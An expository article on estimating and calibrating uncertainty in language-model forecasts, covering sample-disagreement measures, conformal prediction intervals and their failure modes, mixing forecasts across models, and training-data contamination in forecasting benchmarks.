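Someone with time to check only ten forecasts out of a hundred can use the order of the spreads to pick the ten most likely to be wrong. This works even if every spread is ten times too small, because the order stays the same. But someone deciding how much flour to order needs the spread to be the right size, because they need to know how far off the forecast could be.

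In *The Origins of Stochasticity*, Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026) scored 21 uncertainty measures separately on ranking and calibration. The ranking score is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one, so random guessing scores 50%. The calibration error is the average gap between the confidence a measure implies and the share of answers that are right.

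Three of the measures compare repeated draws. NumSet counts how many different meanings the draws contain. SelfCheckGPT checks whether the other draws support an answer. Semantic entropy measures how evenly the probability is divided among the different meanings. These are the results for Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, when it reasoned before answering:

| Measure | Trivia: ranking | Trivia: calibration error | Maths: ranking | Maths: calibration error |
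|---|---|---|---|---|
| NumSet | 84.6% | 34.7 points | 87.1% | 14.7 points |
| SelfCheckGPT | 82.0% | 43.1 points | 90.7% | 9.3 points |
| Semantic entropy | 80.6% | 8.8 points | 74.2% | 22.2 points |

On trivia, the three measures ranked answers about equally well, but SelfCheckGPT's calibration error was almost five times that of semantic entropy. On maths, SelfCheckGPT had the lowest calibration error of the three and semantic entropy had the highest, so a user who chose the best-calibrated measure on trivia would have chosen the worst-calibrated one for maths.

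Disagreement among repeated answers can rank answers fairly well. Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Hesitate*, drew five answers to each of 130 prompts from four models and computed the entropy of the answers, which is zero when all five agree. The ranking score was 80% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 79% for GPT-4o mini, 75% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 64% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o made so few errors that its true score could plausibly be anywhere from 51% to 77%.

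The score also varied by task, from 96% for prompts with a formatting rule, such as a ban on digits, to 68% for maths problems and 66% for multiple-choice questions. With five draws the entropy can take only seven values, so prompts often tie. Arana and colleagues use the entropy to decide when a model should decline to answer or try again, which requires a good ranking but not a calibrated probability.

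For a numerical forecast, even a spread that ranks well doesn't show how many spreads wide the interval should be.

### Using past errors to set the width

A method called conformal prediction can calculate that number from past outcomes. Suppose a user has 99 past questions with known outcomes and wants 90% intervals for new ones.

1. For each past question, the user finds the median and spread of the draws, always with the same model, prompt, settings and number of draws.
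2. The user divides the distance between the outcome and the median by the spread. A median of 100, a spread of 5 and an outcome of 112 give a ratio of 2.4.
3. The user sorts the 99 ratios and takes the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 3.2.
4. The user multiplies the spread on the new question by this ratio. A median of 50 and a spread of 4 give 50 ± 12.8, or 37.2 to 62.8.

With n past questions, the position in the sorted list is (n + 1) times the target coverage, rounded up. Here that is 100 × 0.9 = 90.

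The new question will also have a ratio once its outcome is known. If nothing sets the new question apart from the old ones, its ratio is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the sorted list, so there is a 90% chance that it will be no larger than the 90th. The same argument applies to a model's next draw, but each ratio here depends on a real outcome, so it also reflects the errors that the draws share.

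Formally, the past and new questions must be exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. The corrected intervals then contain the true answer at least 90% of the time on average, even if the errors don't follow a bell curve or the model forecasts poorly. If the spread is unrelated to the error, the average coverage is still right, but the intervals will be too wide on some questions and too narrow on others.

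Epstein and colleagues used a version that adds a distance instead of multiplying. For each of the 500 training questions, they measured how far the answer lay outside the stated interval, counting the distance as negative if the answer was inside. For a 99% target, they took the 496th smallest distance and extended both ends of every new interval by that amount.

On the test questions, coverage rose to 99%, and GPT-4o mini's interval score fell by 54%, from 237.6 to 109.0. Across the three main models, the score fell by an average of 59% at the 99% level and 25% at the 90% level. But 109 is still a very bad score, the same as that of an interval that contains the answer but spans 109 powers of ten. So either the corrected intervals typically span tens of powers of ten, or the few answers they miss lie tens of powers of ten away.

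Hobor and colleagues used the multiplying version, with the width of the stated interval as the spread, and brought coverage close to 95% for most combinations of model and dataset. Their multipliers were typically between 2 and 5. Their formula extends the corrected interval on each side of the estimate by the multiplier times the stated width, so the corrected interval is typically four to ten times as wide as the stated one, although they describe it as two to five times as wide.

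A corrected interval isn't a full probability distribution. Perez-Diaz and colleagues point out that conformal methods guarantee coverage but not calibrated probabilities of events. In the example, the user can't work out the probability that sales will exceed 60 from the interval of 37.2 to 62.8. Yes-or-no events need a different correction, such as the log-odds adjustment in the AIA Forecaster.

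### When the correction fails

The guarantee is an average over all questions. If half of the questions are easy and have 100% coverage while the other half are hard and have 80%, the average is 90%, but anyone who asks only hard questions will get 80% coverage when they expect 90%. Renda and colleagues found that the models' stated distributions were too narrow for company finances and health data but too wide for salaries. A single multiplier for all three would be wrong for each. Separate multipliers would help, but each needs its own set of past questions.

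A small set may also be unrepresentative by chance. The guarantee averages over that luck too, so any particular multiplier may cover more or less than 90% in the long run. If the questions are independent, the risk can be calculated:

| Past questions | Ratio to use for 90% intervals | Chance that long-run coverage is below 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | the largest | 13% |
| 19 | 18th smallest | 8% |
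| 49 | 45th smallest | 2% |
| 99 | 90th smallest | 0.3% |

The guarantee requires at least 19 past questions for a 95% interval and at least 99 for a 99% interval. Hobor and colleagues recommend at least 15 for each model and subject, but 15 is too few at their 95% level. With 15 questions, the rule uses the 16th smallest ratio (0.95 × 16 is 15.2, rounded up), which doesn't exist because there are only 15 ratios.

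For monthly sales, 99 outcomes take more than eight years to collect, and by then the user will have changed models many times. Testing the current model on past months is quicker. But if its training data included those sales figures, its errors on them will be smaller than its errors on future months, and the multiplier will be too small.

The correction can also fail when conditions change. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) describes a test on multiple-choice questions, where the method produces a set of options that should contain the right answer 90% of the time. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, the sets did so 89.9% of the time when the settings matched those used for calibration. In the worst mismatch, coverage fell to 68.5%. (Even with matching settings, the average set contained 7.8 options, on a test with at most ten per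 question. The coverage was right, but the sets ruled out very little.)

A multiplier fitted at one temperature may not work at another. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that raising the temperature made the draws much more scattered but hardly changed the error, so a multiplier fitted at a low temperature would give needlessly wide intervals at a high one. Lowering the temperature after fitting would make the intervals too narrow. Web access can change the errors themselves. In a small experiment by Hobor and colleagues, it raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's median error by 140%, so a multiplier fitted without web search would have been far too small. A multiplier can also fail when the world changes, for example if all 99 past months were calm and a recession starts in the next one.

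Finally, multiplying the spread can't widen the interval when all the draws agree, because the spread is zero. A past question with no spread has an infinite ratio if its median was wrong, and ten such questions out of 99 make the 90th smallest ratio infinite. One solution is to add a small fixed amount to every spread, past and new, before dividing or multiplying by it. If the user adds 1 and the multiplier comes out at 2.5, a forecast with no spread gets an interval of ± 2.5. The guarantee still holds as long as the user chooses the amount without looking at the past outcomes.

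## Dividing a fixed number of samples among several models

A correction fitted to past outcomes can give an interval the right width, but it doesn't change the forecast, so the error shared by all of one model's draws remains. To reduce that error, the user needs forecasts that don't share it, and the obvious source is another model.

A user who can draw five forecasts per question can take all five from the most accurate model, or take some from less accurate models that make different mistakes.

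### Twelve models and 925 people

*Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues, 2024) took the median of forecasts from 12 models on 31 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament that ran from October 2023 to January 2024. The models, all very old now, ranged from GPT-4 to Mistral 7B. The researchers asked each model each question three times, within two days of the question opening, so no model could have seen the answer in training. The median had a Brier score of 0.20, compared with 0.19 for the median human forecast in the tournament, which had 925 participants.

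The difference was not statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the two crowds were equally good. In a further test, the researchers treated the crowds as equivalent if their scores differed by less than 0.081. That margin is almost twenty times the improvement the AIA Forecaster got from averaging ten runs.

The mixture did not beat its best member, and that comparison matters more to someone who can draw only five forecasts. GPT-4 alone scored 0.15, and two other members also did better than the median of all twelve. Chance could explain these gaps too, but nothing in the results favours the mixture over more draws from GPT-4.

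The models also shared a bias toward high forecasts, which taking the median could not remove. Their forecasts averaged 57%, but only 14 of the 31 events (45%) happened.

Adding human forecasts helped more than adding other models. In a second experiment with a longer prompt, GPT-4 scored 0.17 on its own. Its score improved to 0.14 when it revised its forecast after seeing the human median, and a plain average of its original forecast and the human median scored 0.13. Some of that gain came from newer information, because the human forecasts in this experiment came from a later date.

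### Every allowed way to divide five forecasts

*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) tested the five-forecast choice almost directly. The models were Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that the researchers had fine-tuned for forecasting. The 113 yes-or-no questions came from a Metaculus tournament in the second quarter of 2025, after all five models' training data ended. The researchers gathered evidence for each question in advance and drew three forecasts from each model.

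The forecasts were scored with Metaculus' baseline score, which is 100 × (1 + log₂ p), where p is the probability assigned to the actual outcome. A forecast of 50% scores 0, and certainty in the right answer scores 100. A forecast of 70% scores 49 if the event happens and −74 if it does not.

There are 126 ways to divide five forecasts among five models. Aitchison and colleagues allowed at most three from any one model, which left 101. The best division had two forecasts from the fine-tuned model, one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4, and none from Kimi K2.5. They then measured how much the score fell when they excluded a model and chose the best division among the remaining models.

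| Excluded model | Loss in points |
|---|---|
| Grok 4 | about 1.7 |
| Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b | about 0.6 |
| GPT-5 | under 0.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | under 0.1 |

Grok 4 ranked only third in accuracy on its own, but its forecasts differed from Gemini 3 Pro's more than GPT-5's and Kimi K2.5's did. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were similar enough for one to replace the other.

Because each model could supply at most three forecasts, the contest never included five forecasts from the best model. A separate test of three models at a time did include single models, and mixing did better. The best weights were 56% for the fine-tuned model, 26% for Gemini 3 Pro and 18% for GPT-5. Mixing only GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro gained at most 0.6 points over the better of the two.

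The size of Grok 4's contribution is very uncertain. The researchers chose the best division on the same questions they used to score it, and they give no confidence intervals. Excluding a model can never appear to help, because the best of 101 divisions is at least as good as the best of the 40 that leave that model out. The result could also depend on a few questions. If Grok 4 raises the mixture's forecast from 10% to 20% and the event happens, the score on that question rises by 100 points and the average rises by 0.9. Two such questions would account for the whole 1.7 points. Aitchison and colleagues consider the ranking of the contributions robust and the amounts only indicative, but with 113 questions even the ranking could be partly due to chance.

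The scoring is also slightly biased towards mixtures. It used the mean of three draws as each model's forecast, even when the model was allotted only one draw, so the winning mixture used twelve draws rather than five.

### Medians of a mixed sample

Aitchison and colleagues combined the forecasts with a weighted mean. A median would have made much less use of Grok 4, because it depends on which side of the middle a dissenting forecast falls but not on how far away it is. Suppose four forecasts are 20%, 22%, 25% and 27%, and the fifth is 70%. The mean is 33% and the median is 25%. If the fifth forecast were 30%, the mean would fall to 25% but the median would not change.

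How the draws are divided matters more for a median than for a mean. The median of five numbers lies within the range of any three of them, because only the other two can fall outside that range. If three of the five forecasts come from one model and agree closely, the median will be almost the same as that model's forecast, whatever the other two are. Anyone taking a median should therefore avoid giving one model a majority of the draws.

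### Better than the average member, worse than the best

The Fermi study by Fortuna and Bertalanič seems to support the opposite conclusion. They formed all 4,928 possible mixtures of two to five of their 15 models and took five draws in total from each mixture. For the five models closest to each other in accuracy, the mixture's error was 6.6% lower than the models' average error when each supplied all five draws. The typical gain across all mixtures was similar, about four times the gain from increasing a single model's draws from one to five.

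But no mixture beat five draws from the most accurate model, gpt-oss-20b. The closest combined it with Qwen3.6-27B, and its error was 0.056 powers of ten higher. (These figures are for averages on the logarithmic scale. With medians, one mixture of the 4,928 came out significantly ahead, which could easily be luck.)

The two findings are compatible because they use different comparisons. As with repeated draws from one model, averaging makes a mixture almost certain to beat the average of its members. Beating the best member is harder. Let the typical errors of two unbiased models be a and b, with a the smaller, and let r be the correlation between their errors. An even mixture has an expected squared error of

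(a² + b² + 2rab)/4

Suppose two models' forecast errors have mean zero, standard deviations a and b (with a the smaller), and positive correlation r. The equal-weight average of their forecasts has mean squared error (a² + b² + 2rab)/4, which is below a² only if b/a is less than √(r² + 3) − r. If the user can choose the weights, some mixture beats the better model whenever b/a is less than 1/r.

| Correlation between the models' errors | Even mixture wins if the weaker model's error is less than | Some mixture wins if it is less than |
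|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.73 times the better model's | no limit |
| 0.3 | 1.46 times | 3.33 times |
| 0.6 | 1.23 times | 1.67 times |
| 0.8 | 1.11 times | 1.25 times |
| 0.9 | 1.05 times | 1.11 times |

Aitchison and colleagues' five models scored within a few points of each other, so mixing them could be worthwhile even if their errors differed only modestly. The 15 models in the Fermi study varied much more in accuracy, with the average error of a single draw ranging from 1.69 to 2.87 powers of ten. Most mixtures with gpt-oss-20b therefore combined its samples with those of considerably worse models. Across the five-model mixtures, a mixture's error had a correlation of 0.98 with the average error of its members, but only −0.10 with how closely their errors were correlated. The differences in accuracy were large enough to swamp any effect of correlated errors, so this result doesn't show that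 correlation is unimportant in general.

The Fermi study also used absolute error. By this measure, mixing models helps less than the table suggests, because it helps only on questions where the models err in opposite directions. These models often erred in the same direction. All 15 tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones, so no weighted average of them could be unbiased on either.

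Choosing models from different developers may not help much. On Fermi problems, two models' average errors on each question had a correlation of 0.83 whether or not the models came from the same family. The Metaculus review recommends drawing on different families, which takes little effort, but doing so would not have made these errors noticeably more independent. Fortuna and Bertalanič can't say why the models share errors. Similar training text, the wording of the questions and mistakes in the answer key would all have this effect.

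### Pairs of weaker models with fitted weights

A user may not have access to the best model because it is too expensive or because the data must stay on site. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested whether two weaker models can substitute for it. They took forecasts by 70 models from ForecastBench and arranged the models in 16 overlapping groups whose members had answered at least 1,000 of the same questions. In each group, they identified the model with the best Brier score and combined the others in pairs, 1,121 in total. They fitted each pair's weights on half of the questions and tested the pair on the other half.

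With fitted weights, at least one pair matched or beat the best model in 11 of the 16 groups. But the largest group had 136 pairs to choose from, and the researchers picked the winning pair by its score on the test questions. A user who picked a pair at random would have matched the best model 28% of the time with fitted weights and 6% of the time with a plain mean. Larger mixtures added little, matching or beating the best model in 12 groups with three models and 11 with four or five.

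Much of the benefit of fitting seems to come from lowering the forecasts rather than combining them. The weights did not have to add up to 1. In one group's best pair, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a weight of 0.45 and Mistral Large had 0.23, so if both models forecast 60%, the combined forecast was 41%. This pair scored 0.152, compared with 0.180 for the group's best model, Claude 3 Opus. In all five groups that Peng and colleagues single out for the largest gains, the best pair's weights added up to between 0.66 and 0.79. Such weights would correct a lean towards "yes" like the one Schoenegger and colleagues found.

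Peng and colleagues checked whether correcting one weaker model at a time would work as well as pairing models. The best corrected model matched the group's best pair in only two of the 16 groups, so pairing seems to add something beyond the correction. But they did not apply the correction to the strongest model. A user with enough past outcomes to fit weights for a pair could also use them to correct a single strong model, which would be a fairer comparison.

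### Models that already know the answer

These comparisons depend on knowing which models are accurate and how their errors are related. Both are easy to get wrong if some models learned the outcomes in training. For example, if one of five models forecasting an election was trained on text that reports the result, it will look more accurate than the other four, and its errors will look independent of theirs. Any method of choosing a mixture will then favour that model, even though it will have no such advantage on the next election.

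Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, measured this effect, known as contamination. He asked 15 models, without web access, about 208 questions from Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. He then compared the results with those on 94 questions that were settled after 1 September 2025, when the training data of all the models had ended. (Of these, 48 were among the 208 and the rest were new.)

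| Mean forecast of | Brier score, all 208 questions | Brier score, 94 uncontaminated questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ten commercial models | 0.254 | 0.312 |
| Five small open models | 0.345 | 0.340 |

The small models' score was 35.8% worse than the commercial models' on the full set but only 8.9% worse on the uncontaminated questions. The gap narrowed almost entirely because of worse scores from the commercial models, whose training data was mostly more recent. In the ranking of individual models, Claude Opus 4.6 fell from second place to ninth, and Llama 3.1 8B rose from fourteenth to sixth. Douven notes that 94 questions are too few for a stable ranking. Even so, someone who used the full set to choose one model for all five forecasts would have had little reason to trust that choice.

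On the uncontaminated questions, the mean of all 15 models' forecasts scored 0.313 and the median 0.343. Both are worse than the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 50% would get. The mean probably did better because the models were overconfident and often disagreed, which pulls the mean towards 50% but leaves the median near the majority's forecasts.

Douven also fitted weights to the 160 older questions using logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. The weighted combination scored 0.241 on the uncontaminated questions, better than any single model. Nine of the 15 weights were negative, so a higher forecast from one of those models lowered the combined forecast. Douven concludes that the method uses differences between the models' errors. As evidence, he cites a formula that scores 0.243 using only the difference between Gemini Pro's forecast and Claude Haiku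 4.5's. But that formula can only produce probabilities between 27% and 73%, and always answering 50% would score 0.25. Most of the formula's improvement on the mean therefore comes from staying near 50%, and the disagreement between the two models contributes little, if anything.

The other studies are less exposed to contamination. Schoenegger and colleagues asked about events that had not happened yet, and ForecastBench collects its forecasts before the outcomes are known. Aitchison and colleagues had weaker protection because they relied on training cutoff dates and limits on what the search could return.

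### What disagreement between models adds

The spread of one model's draws leaves out item-level error entirely, but draws from different models can reveal part of it. Fortuna and Bertalanič's figures allow a rough estimate of the size of that part. The errors of two draws had a correlation of about 0.91 when they came from the same model and 0.59 when they came from different models. Apart from overall bias, the squared error of a typical draw therefore divides as follows.

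| Part of the error | Share of squared error | Appears in the spread of |
|---|---|---|
| Differs from draw to draw | 9% | any sample |
| Specific to one model | 32% | draws from different models only |
| Common to the models | 59% | no sample |

Dividing the samples among several models can greatly improve the intervals. Suppose again that errors follow a bell curve and that the models are equally accurate. A user takes five samples and reports their mean plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations as a 95% interval. The interval contains the true value about 43% of the time if all five samples come from one model, and about 80% of the time if each comes from a different model. The combined estimate improves much less, with a typical error about 15% smaller.

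The interval is still too narrow because the models share some of their error, and overall bias makes this worse. In the Fermi study, every model's average error was positive, so combining all 15 did not reduce the bias, whereas independent biases would have shrunk by a factor of nearly four. Disagreement between models would not have revealed the lean towards "yes" that Schoenegger and colleagues found either, since most of the models leaned the same way. For yes-or-no events, differences between the models' probabilities also leave out the uncertainty that each probability expresses.

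A wide spread can also come from one bad model. Adding a model that guesses wildly widens the interval on every question, including those the other models answer well, and makes the combined forecast worse.

None of these studies tested whether the combined forecasts were less accurate on questions where the models disagreed more. The results on 29 Fermi questions hint that they might be. These were the questions on which the middle half of the models' estimates lay within a factor of ten, but the models differed from the answer key by a factor of more than 30. The researchers could verify four of the answers independently, and in all four the models were right and the key was wrong. Close agreement on a badly wrong answer therefore seems to have been rare, although this is less reassuring if the models seldom agreed.

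The conformal method can set the width of an interval from a mixed sample just as it does for one model. The multiplier is specific to that mixture, so replacing any model means refitting the multiplier.
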